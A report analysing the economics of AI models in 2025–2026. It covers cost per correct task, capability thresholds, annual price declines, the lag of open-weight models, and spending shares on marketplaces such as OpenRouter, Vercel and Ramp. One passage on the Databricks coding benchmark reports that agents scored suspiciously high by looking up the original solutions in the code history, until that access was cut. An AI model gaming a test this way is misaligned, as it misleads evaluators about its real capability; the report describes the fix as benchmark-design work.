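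*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares the expected cost of a correct answer from the cheapest suitable model with the cost of a human expert. If no model can solve a problem, the models' cost per correct answer is infinite, however cheap their tokens are.

Signal65's results allow a rough version of the break-even calculation. Fable 5.1 cost $2.46 per correct task, about $1.10 more than Opus 5. Across five office roles, Shrout estimated that about 7 in 100 chains of tasks would fail with Fable and 14 with Opus. The chains average 3.2 steps, so if each step costs as much as a test task, Fable adds about $3.50 per chain, or $350 per 100 chains. That would prevent about seven failures, so Fable is worth buying when a failed chain costs more than about $50. Shrout's rule of thumb gives a lower figure because it compares the seven failures with the $1.10 for a single task.

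### Quality and cost in 2026

Databricks, which sells software for managing data and AI, tests coding agents on changes that its own engineers made. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues describe the benchmark in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*. They took recent changes written by people, stated the goal of each without giving away the solution, and held back the tests that came with it. An agent passes if its code passes those tests. Some early scores were suspiciously high, and the team found that agents could look up the original solution in the code's history, so they cut off access to that history.

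In their July 2026 results, the model with the lower token price cost more per task. Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet cost $2.09 per task, against $1.94 for Opus, and passed fewer tasks (81% against 87%).

The Databricks AI Index, which the company updates regularly, had results for newer models in November. The figures below for GPT-6 Luna and Opus 5.5 come from Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). The other two are less certain because they come from Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), which AI agents wrote and published without human review.

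| Model | Tasks passed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 96% | $7.47 |
| Muse Wonder | 95% | $1.53 |
| Opus 5.5 | 89.1% | $1.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.1% | $0.05 |

Opus 5.5 costs more than Luna but doesn't succeed more often on these tasks. Muse Wonder is worth its higher price over Luna if a failure costs more than about $25, which is perhaps fifteen minutes of an engineer's time. Fable 5.1 is worth its higher price over Muse Wonder only if a failure costs at least about $600, and the one-point difference in their success rates could easily be chance. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3, each passed 93.1% of the tasks.

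The benchmark probably understates what the best models are worth, because Gaba and colleagues selected self-contained, easily checked changes with good tests, and the top scores are bunched near the maximum, as on MMLU. Databricks also has a commercial interest in the result, because it hosts open-weight models and sells routing.

The models still differ clearly on harder coding tasks. Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, used tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 of 50 and typically made well over a hundred calls per task. In a test on 30 tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B solved five, and MiniCPM5-2B, which is small enough for a laptop, solved none.

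Customer support is closer to having a fixed requirement. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained small models to follow set procedures for booking travel, fixing problems with Zoom and handling insurance claims. They wrote each procedure as a flowchart and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate thousands of example conversations. On the Zoom and insurance tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 87–98% as high as Sonnet on quality. Across all three tasks, the small models cost 128 to 462 times less per conversation.

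Sonnet also simulated the customers and graded the conversations, although a second grader, GPT-4.1, gave similar results. Real customers may be less predictable. The small model scored lowest for accuracy on the Zoom task, which required knowledge of the product as well as the procedure. It also failed in 9% of the insurance conversations, and a few badly handled claims could cost more than the insurer saves on tokens.

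Signal65 found a similar trade-off in customer service. Fable 5.1 made half as many weighted errors as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but cost $2.46 per correct task, compared with $0.52 for GLM-5.2. Shrout recommends Fable where an invented policy would be unacceptable and request volume is low, and GLM for the same work at high volume.

In finance, whether a product gains from a better model depends on how difficult the task is. On Model ML's own benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored within a point of GPT-6 Astra on analytical finance at 86% lower cost, but Astra's lead was larger on more complex work. The same Gemini model can be expensive for other products. On Databricks' coding tasks, it needed an average of 140 turns per task and cost $11.97, according to Le Fil IA.

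### Are weaker models with good tools already enough?

Besides the display bug that Fable fixed in a roundabout way, Raffel cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training models rises about fivefold each year. Where models are already quite helpful, Raffel finds it hard to imagine groundbreaking benefits from better ones, and suggests that the extra capability may mostly let people be lazy. The alternative is to put more work into the systems around smaller models. Raffel points to reports that, with the right harness, small open-weight models are nearly as useful for coding as the best closed models from late 2025.

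Some of the evidence supports this. Belcak and colleagues estimated in 2025 that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls to large models in three open-source agent systems (cited in *Exstill*, 2026). Databricks, testing its own product, reports that its specialised agent for data work got 76.6% of tasks right at $0.55 each, compared with 72.1% at $1.09 for the best general coding agent.

But good instructions can't always make up for a weak model. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) used 40 tasks to compare rewriting an agent's instructions with changing its model. Having a larger model write the instructions made no clear difference. Running the agent on the larger model raised its success rate by 26.7 percentage points with one version of the instructions and added less than three cents per task. By the break-even calculation, the larger model is worth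 using whenever a failure costs more than about ten cents.

Other tasks became practical only when the models themselves improved. In an OpenAI customer story, Singhvi of Databricks says GPT-5.4 could not read all the digits correctly in old scanned documents, while GPT-5.5 was a large step forward. Such errors might have made the earlier model useless to a company processing invoices, however low its price.

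Models have improved even more on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, although it consists of games, not commercial work. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, but all the frontier models tested scored below 1%, according to R&D World. GPT-6 Astra later took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, in a run that used OpenAI's own software for managing the model's context. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, called the result a step-function change. That run cost $18,817, and a run with the standard setup cost $26,098.

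Raffel claims only that smaller models may be enough for some tasks, and this evidence is consistent with that. But people have to spend time and money building the tools that let a weaker model do the task. A support service that follows the same few procedures a million times can spread that cost over all those uses. A general assistant can't, because it gets a different request each time, so a model that builds its own tools, as Fable did, may be cheaper overall.

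### Why thresholds move

A harness can lower the capability threshold by dividing a task into parts that need different models. In Gu and Lin's Delegent system, a frontier model plans the work and does the main coding, while a small model searches files and runs tests. With Qwen3.8-27B as the small model, GPT-6.1-Sol still solved 29 of the 50 DeepSWE tasks, and the cost of using it fell from $2.11 to $0.70 per task. But the typical task took 38 minutes instead of 25.

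The tiny MiniCPM5-2B, which solved no tasks alone, was almost as useful an assistant. The pair solved only 22 tasks without a short instruction telling the frontier model what to delegate. The harness lowered the model capability needed for searching and testing, but not for leading the work. A buyer would still need a frontier model, but would pay its developer about a third as much per task.

Routing applies the same idea to whole tasks. The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine* reports that only 12% of coding requests from Databricks engineers were highly complex, yet the most expensive models had been the default. In *Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway*, Mathur, Zhou and colleagues report that the company's router outperformed every individual model on its internal coding tests, at 65% of Opus 5's cost per task. They expect routing to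 be harder in real use, because the router chooses a model from the first message, and people often begin with a vague request and then change the subject.

A harness can also make the same model cheaper to use. Gaba and colleagues found that a task sometimes cost more than twice as much with one harness as with another, with no difference in quality, mainly because one harness sent the model about a third as much text at each turn. In December, Databricks said that lighter harnesses and less reasoning had cut costs by about half (EconoTimes, *Databricks says coding agent changes cut AI costs by about half*).

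The threshold rises again when users expect more. To finish 80% of 20-step tasks, a model can fail at no more than about 1.1% of steps. If users start giving it 200-step tasks and expect the same success rate, the limit drops to about 0.11%, and a model that only just met the old limit now fails ten times too often. A competitor can raise expectations, as Anthropic did for GitHub Copilot when programmers came to expect agents that could complete whole tasks.

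However, buyers do not take every upgrade. Databricks decided against moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 because the improvement did not justify the extra cost, according to Le Fil IA. It later made Opus 5.5 its default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after measuring a 29% lower cost per session than with its predecessor. Even when the requirement stays the same, a better model can be worth adopting if it does the work faster or at lower cost. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

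## How fast does a given level of capability become cheap and widely available?

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average list price of the AI models on sale rose by about 7% a year, while the price of a given level of capability fell. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) explains how both can happen. Developers seldom change a model's price once it is on sale. They release a better model at about the price of the one it surpasses, so a company that always buys the best gets more for its money but doesn't spend less. A company that needs only the capability of last year's best model can switch to a newer model at a fraction of the old price. The time until that cheaper model arrives limits how long a developer can charge extra for being first.

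### The price of a fixed level of capability

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the price of a given level of capability falls about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes the method. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, Epoch looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. It measured the cost per question, which depends on both the number of tokens a model writes and the price per token. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

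In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The price fell more than 80-fold a year, far faster than average. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of capability, by about 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that the first developer to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology remove it.

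Earlier estimates also showed prices falling quickly. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) called the trend "LLMflation". *Photons = Tokens* (2026) recounts that Appenzeller, who wrote the a16z piece, put the fall at tenfold a year, from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between November 2021 and late 2024. In 2025 Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These estimates measured the price per token, so they didn't account for newer reasoning models using many more tokens, because they work through a problem in writing before they answer.

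Lower prices can make a project feasible. Benjamin Dichter wanted a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and judge whether each had reused data from a public archive. In CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, he estimated that this would have cost several thousand dollars in March 2026. By August, the job cost a little over $100 at the same level of capability.

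Other methods give much slower declines. Zhu estimated how the price of a token varies with capability across all the models on sale, rather than just the cheapest at each score, and how that relationship changed from month to month. At constant capability, the price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%), but it didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found a fall of about 70% a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace where buyers can switch between models from almost every developer.

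| What the estimate follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% |
| Quality-adjusted price on OpenRouter (Zhang and colleagues) | about 70% |
| List price per token at constant capability, across all models (Zhu) | about 40% |
| List price per token of the same model over time (Zhu) | about 7% |

The rows cover different periods and tests, but much of the difference comes from how readily a buyer switches models. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears might save about 92%, while one who never switches saves almost nothing.

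It is less clear how much the cost of a finished task has fallen. Zhu could not establish any decline per task after adjusting for quality. But Zhu's token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's estimate, which is too little data to contradict that estimate.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, suggests how both results could be right. The cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply. But on questions that both older and newer models answered correctly, the median cost of a correct answer fell only from 5.2 to 3.9 cents. That fall came from cheap models that could now answer correctly. On any one question, a correct answer became more expensive, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

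On the same benchmark, the price rises steeply near the top score. A score of about 88% costs less than $3 for all 150 answers, and 95% costs about $8. The last 3.5 points, or about five more correct answers, cost another $20. That is nearly $4 per extra correct answer, while most of the others cost a cent or two.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

When an open-weight model reaches a level of capability, any company with the hardware can offer that capability. The usual way to measure how far the model lags behind closed models is to take its score and count back to the date when a closed model first reached that score. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months.

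The lags measured more recently for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, measured in September 2026, and six to seven months for cybersecurity, measured in October. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Because these tests measure different things, they don't establish that the overall lag is growing.

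An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable than the best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scores 51 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 matched it, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 60. A buyer can't infer from the 3.4-month lag behind GPT-5.4 how long an open-weight model will take to match Fable 5.

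Public benchmarks may also understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, and the questions can leak into its training data. Training a small model on a larger one's answers may similarly inflate its scores. Epoch AI notes that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall.

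The lag can be even longer in practice. A model that has caught up on short questions may still fail at agent work, because errors compound over a long task. A company also has to test the new model, adapt its harness and find somewhere to run it. This matters little to a shop whose chatbot needs only what the best models could do two years ago, because even a ten-month lag would be over by now.

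### Why capability gets cheaper

Better hardware explains only a small part of the fall in price. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated that hardware improvements lowered the price of a fixed score by a factor of about 1.3 a year. They estimated that better algorithms lowered it by a further factor of about 3 a year for open-weight models, although the estimate for GPQA Diamond had a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Together, the two lowered the price about fourfold a year.

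"Algorithms" here covers several improvements, which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes. Better training lets a small model match an older, larger one. In distillation, for example, a developer has a strong model write out its reasoning on many problems and trains a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model costs less per request. Companies have also improved how they serve models. With speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one.

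Newer models also reason in fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch expects progress to slow eventually, because below some size a model probably can't do general work as an agent, however well its developer distils it.

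When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and compete by offering different terms. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and for how much. Doubleword, for instance, charges the same price as Moonshot for immediate answers from Moonshot's Kimi K3, and half that price to customers who can wait overnight.

Closed developers lower prices as well. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that capability near the frontier became two to three times cheaper over eight days in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. At a lower capability level, OpenAI's Luna cost $0.21 per task, less than the $0.32 for GLM-5.2, the cheapest model at that level a week earlier. At the end of the month, the Chinese developer DeepSeek updated V4 Flash, which scored about the same for roughly $0.03, according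 to a chart reproduced by Willison.

Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because frontier developers also keep lowering their prices at every level of performance. Luna's price supports this, at least until DeepSeek's update. But a developer that matches an open-weight model's price keeps the customer and gives up most of its premium, so Tabarrok's argument holds better for sales than for profit margins.

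In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that part of the fall in prices could be a subsidy rather than a drop in costs, because investors have let AI companies make large losses while they build the technology. If so, prices could rise again when the investors want a return.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

Open-weight models were once much further behind closed ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored Meta's Llama 2 at 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7 on a combined scale. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

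DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. Part of the saving came from a "mixture of experts" design, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion.

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, treats R1 as settling the question and concludes that training large models is "not a durable competitive moat". But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1, when an open-weight developer had nearly caught up. Closed developers then pulled ahead again. R1 is therefore better evidence that a lead can disappear quickly than that it cannot be rebuilt.

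Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, just behind Sol at 59 and Fable 5 at 60. A Vox article that ChinaTechNews reposted as *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) counted three Chinese models close to the frontier in two months, and suggested that frontier AI could become a low-margin business.

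K3 is open-weight but far too large for a laptop. Moonshot trained it to work with parameters stored in four bits each, as SemiAnalysis notes, but even at that size they would take up roughly 1.4 terabytes of memory. K3 isn't especially cheap either, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot's earlier K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis found that K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6 on the same tests, but at those prices its output for the whole set would still have cost about $2,000, compared with about $660 for K2.6. An open-weight developer that approaches the frontier may thus raise its prices towards those of its closed rivals.

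OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for Sol, so K3's output tokens cost half as much. That advantage disappears if K3 needs twice as many to finish the same task. If Sol writes 10,000 tokens, its output costs $0.30. K3's output costs $0.15 if it also writes 10,000 tokens, but $0.45 if it writes 30,000. With input included, if both models read three tokens for every one they write, K3 loses its price advantage once it uses about 1.9 times as many tokens as Sol.

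Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $0.94 per task in July, against Sol's $1.04. K3 was about 10% cheaper per task, although its tokens were 40% to 50% cheaper, which implies that it used between 1.5 and 1.8 times as many tokens as Sol. Artificial Analysis' later comparison, *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, used a revised set of tests and ran both models at their low reasoning setting. In that comparison, Sol cost $0.26 per task and K3 cost $1.15. These are costs per attempt, so a buyer would also need to know how often each model succeeds.

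A commodity is something whose units are interchangeable, such as oil. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Ben Thompson (2026), who writes Stratechery, argues that tokens aren't a commodity because one model may need many more of them than another to reach the same answer. Buyers can interchange correct answers, however many tokens each one took. Thompson also points out that free weights save a company the cost of developing a model but not the cost of running it. That cost depends on how much memory the model takes up, how well the host shares its processors among requests, and how many tokens each answer needs.

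Models differ widely in how many unnecessary tokens they produce. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a test of 25 models in which the share of such tokens varied about ninefold, with little relation to model size. It also cites a 2025 analysis by the AI developer Nous Research, which found that closed frontier models needed considerably fewer tokens than open-weight ones.

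Thompson thinks the frontier developers will be fine, and is right that cheap tokens alone won't undercut them. But if correct answers are interchangeable, developers that can produce them compete on cost per answer, and the one with the lowest cost wins the sale. Sol may have had the lowest cost in July for work that both models could do. For easier work, it competed with GLM-5.2 at $0.32 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.04.

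### The price cuts of autumn 2026

Prices near the frontier fell again that autumn, mainly because of new models. 字母AI's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's finances, describes three releases. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index at 40% of the cost per task. Nineteen days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which was about as good as Fable 5.1 at most tasks and cost 40% as much per token. On 13 October Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, with input and output prices a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's.

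Opus 5.5 may have saved buyers more than its token price suggests. In the Databricks coding tests, it cost about 22% as much per task as Fable 5.1, so it apparently used fewer tokens as well, though it also passed fewer tasks. GPT-6 Luna matched Opus 5.5 in those tests at about a thirtieth of the cost, so that level of coding ability cost far less than the reduced flagship prices suggest.

Google models with the same token price can differ widely in cost per answer. Gemini 4 Carbon is stronger than Argon and costs the same per token, but on *Razavi-Bench* it wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer. Carbon had the top score on that benchmark, and recent Fable and Opus models cost more than twice as much as Carbon on the same questions.

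### How long a lead lasts

A frontier developer's lead in capability over its rivals now tends to last weeks. The best open-weight models follow several months later. Frontier developers' own cheap models can arrive sooner. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that today's budget models match the flagship models from one quarter earlier on most benchmarks of agent and professional work. At Epoch's average rate of price decline, a task that costs $1 with the cheapest adequate model today would cost about 28 cents in six months, and less if the capability is new.

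Zhang and colleagues tracked each model version's share of revenue on OpenRouter, starting four weeks after it appeared so that buyers had time to adopt it. The median frontier version lost half its share within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. Price competition between existing versions accounted for almost none of the loss, as one would expect if developers rarely change prices after launch.

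A falling share did not always mean falling revenue, because the marketplace was growing fast. The median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than it had near the start. If the marketplace had grown only as fast as the largest developers' own revenue, that version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. OpenRouter's customers also find it unusually easy to switch models, while large companies that have built and tested their systems around one model probably take longer.

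A developer can stay ahead for much longer than any of its models if it keeps releasing better ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries over into its next versions loses about 40% to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a single version. The advantage then comes from being able to produce the next model, which the developer has to pay for each time.

How long a version keeps its customers also depends on what they use it for. A frontier version's share of use halved in about nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. Translation customers may have had no reason to switch to a better model because the one they had already met their needs. If so, a technical lead would be worth least in the uses where a developer's customers stay longest.

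## Do buyers pay extra for the best models?

Buyers pay several times more per token for closed models than for open-weight ones, and closed models receive most of the spending in every dataset that separates the two. But open-weight models now process most of the tokens on two marketplaces where switching is easy. The models that gained the most new spending in autumn 2026 were nearly as good as the best and cost much less. Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell or invest in AI services, and each has data on only part of the market.

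### Most of the tokens but a quarter of the money

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that passed through the marketplace between December 2025 and November 2026. Open-weight models processed 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

If closed models accounted for about 74% of spending and 22% of tokens, and open-weight models for the rest, the average closed token cost about ten times as much as the average open-weight token. OpenRouter doesn't say which week its spending share comes from. If it comes from the week of 9 November, when open-weight models had 73% of tokens, the ratio is closer to eight.

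Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway and reports its token and spending figures for the same months. In July, open-weight models accounted for 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026). In August, they accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026). Their token share passed 70% for the first time in the October edition of Vercel's index (heise online, *Vercel-Index*, 2026).

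In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates that open models account for 19% of companies' AI use, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of their AI spending. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

| Source and period | Open-weight share of tokens or use | Open-weight share of spending | Implied price of a closed token |
|---|---|---|---|
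| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73–78% | about 26% | 8 to 10 times as high |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 8 times |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 19% | 4% | 6 times |

The sources differ far more on how much companies use open-weight models than on the price gap. Many of OpenRouter's customers are small software developers, and its figures exclude everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In November 2025, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated OpenRouter's share of the market for running models at just under 1%.

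Use of closed models grew even as their share of tokens fell. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Over that period, closed models' weekly tokens rose roughly 15-fold, from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion. Paid spending on the marketplace grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Closed models received three-quarters of the November total, so spending on them grew at least about sixfold, even if they had received all the spending in January. Since early October, however, marketplace spending has grown more slowly than token use.

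### What token and spending shares can and cannot show

A model's token share shows how much text it processes, which helps in judging how much work buyers will trust to a cheap model, but tokens are not equal units of work. Agents send earlier instructions and files back to the model at every step, and model developers keep this repeated text in a cache and charge much less for it. On OpenRouter, a new input token costs on average nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one.

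The same model at the same prices can cost one customer about seven times as much per token as another, depending on the mix of tokens each uses. If an agent's tokens are 90% cached input, 9% new input and 1% output, its average token costs 1.9 times the cached-input rate. In a chat with 70% new input and 30% output, the average token costs 14 times that rate. OpenRouter attributes much of the growth in open-weight use to agents, so part of the gap in cost per token between closed and open-weight models is probably due to differences in the work they are used for.

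Spending share shows which models buyers think are worth paying for, but it also depends on prices. In the OpenRouter example, suppose closed developers doubled their prices and lost a third of their tokens to open-weight models. Their share of spending would still rise from 74% to about 78%. Vercel's spending figures also value every request at list price, so they miss any discounts large customers have negotiated.

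Neither share shows profit, because neither includes costs. If closed models bring in $74 of every $100 spent, but cost $50 to run and $30 to train, their developers lose $6. When customers pay to use an open-weight model, the money may go to another company that hosts it, and the developer may get nothing.

### Which businesses pay for frontier models

Ramp, an American provider of corporate cards and bill-payment software, can see what its customers pay AI companies. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Ramp counts subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented computing power as AI spending (TechInformed, 2026). Actual payments are better evidence than survey answers, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses.

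*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the frontier models Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra took 69.5% of spending in October 2026, up from 67.7% the month before. In December, Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, disputed the saying that "you don't need a Ferrari to go to the grocery store" in *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026). Frontier models account for 25.2% of spending in the first month a firm spends $100 on AI, and 64% by month 21.

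This is good evidence that firms don't simply try an expensive model and then settle for a cheap one, but weaker evidence that they need more capability as they gain experience. Firms still buying after 21 months are probably those that found the most uses for AI, and the models on sale changed greatly in that time.

In the December analysis, Kharazian also defines a frontier model by price, as one that costs more than $15 per million output tokens. This excludes Moonshot's Kimi K3, which costs exactly $15, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which launched at about $10. OpenAI charged $20 for Sol in September, so a 25% price cut would remove Sol from the category even if customers used it exactly as much as before. Kharazian is therefore measuring spending on expensive models, which is not quite the same as spending on the most capable ones.

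Willingness to pay is also concentrated in a few firms. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Most of these businesses are venture-backed technology and finance companies. The median firm in this top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI in October, compared with $16.32 for the median firm in the whole sample. A frontier developer can therefore have very high sales while most businesses buy almost nothing from it.

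Open models account for only 1% of spending through Ramp, not counting companies that run the models themselves. Kharazian compares them to low-cost airlines, which hold down larger rivals' fares more than you would expect from their market share.

Menlo Ventures also finds that frontier developers took 69% of companies' spending on using AI, up from 50% a year earlier. It puts that spending, which excludes developing models, at $177 billion by September 2026. The frontier developers' share includes finished products such as their coding agents, whose sales grew from $1 billion to $24 billion. Customers who buy Claude Code pay for a harness as well as a model, so the 69% doesn't measure what buyers would pay for a better model alone.

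Surveys differ on which developer leads. Menlo puts Anthropic's share of what companies spend on renting models directly at 55% and OpenAI's at 31%. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, an earlier a16z survey of chief information officers at large companies, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. Anthropic may have gained share between the surveys, since a16z already saw it gaining, but some of the difference probably comes from asking different companies about different kinds of spending.

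### The case that cheaper models are winning

At the end of 2025, the investor Tunguz concluded from OpenRouter's data that closed developers had kept their pricing power even though open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper (Tunguz, 2025). In the GPT-4 era, he had predicted that value in the model layer would collapse.

By August 2026, Tunguz was less sure. He calculated that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models that scored more than 10% below that week's best (Tunguz 2026). In one August week, six models produced 80% of the tokens in his sample. On average, weighted by use, they had 77% of the best model's benchmark score and cost $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5.

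These figures show that most text passes through models well below the frontier, but they don't show that buyers were abandoning it. The share of tokens outside the frontier rose only from about 82% to 85% over the half-year that Tunguz studied. He also acknowledged that OpenRouter doesn't capture traffic on the model developers' own services, where much frontier use takes place.

In October, Tunguz (2026) went further in *A Change in AI Strategy*, asking whether models had "just reached commodity status". One of his main pieces of evidence was that frontier models' share of tokens among Ramp's customers had slipped from 53% in August to the mid-40s. The figure comes from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), which adds that 45% was still higher than at the start of July. Tunguz also cited a 9.7% fall in August, to $7,205, in spending per employee at the top 1% of firms. That spending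 had more than recovered by October, although it slipped again in November.

Frontier models accounted for about 45% of tokens and 67.7% of spending on Ramp in September. If the two measurements cover roughly the same weeks, a frontier token cost about 2.6 times as much as other tokens on average. This gap is much smaller than the one between closed and open-weight models, because most of Ramp's cheaper tokens also come from closed models, such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. A company can often save money by switching to a cheaper model from the same supplier.

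Many companies are choosing cheaper models. Ramp heard from businesses that had made a cheaper model the default for all employees because it performed well enough. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July and by a further 23.2% in August. Vercel found that the July fall came entirely from customers choosing different models, since the average price would hardly have changed if they had kept June's mix.

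In the same data, other customers switched to more expensive models. The median team's cost per token fell by only 2.9% in July. A quarter of teams, typically those that had been paying well above the average, cut theirs by more than 30%. Another quarter paid at least 20% more per token, usually after paying less than the average. One would expect this pattern if companies were learning which tasks need a strong model, but not if they were generally moving to the cheapest one.

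Customer support is the clearest case of growing AI spending that may not need frontier models. On Ramp, support teams' share of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, though engineering teams still accounted for 72%. Kharazian suspects that the support money pays for chatbots and expects such work to rely on cheaper, faster models. This fits the evidence that trained small models can follow set support procedures. If support spending keeps growing faster than engineering spending, frontier models' share of spending should eventually fall, but it rose slightly in October.

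Larger companies are also using more open-weight models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that these models' share of tokens on Databricks' gateway rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Databricks draws on thousands of companies, but its comparison of open and closed models leaves out requests that customers send directly to a closed model's developer. Open-weight models therefore probably make up a smaller share of these companies' total AI use.

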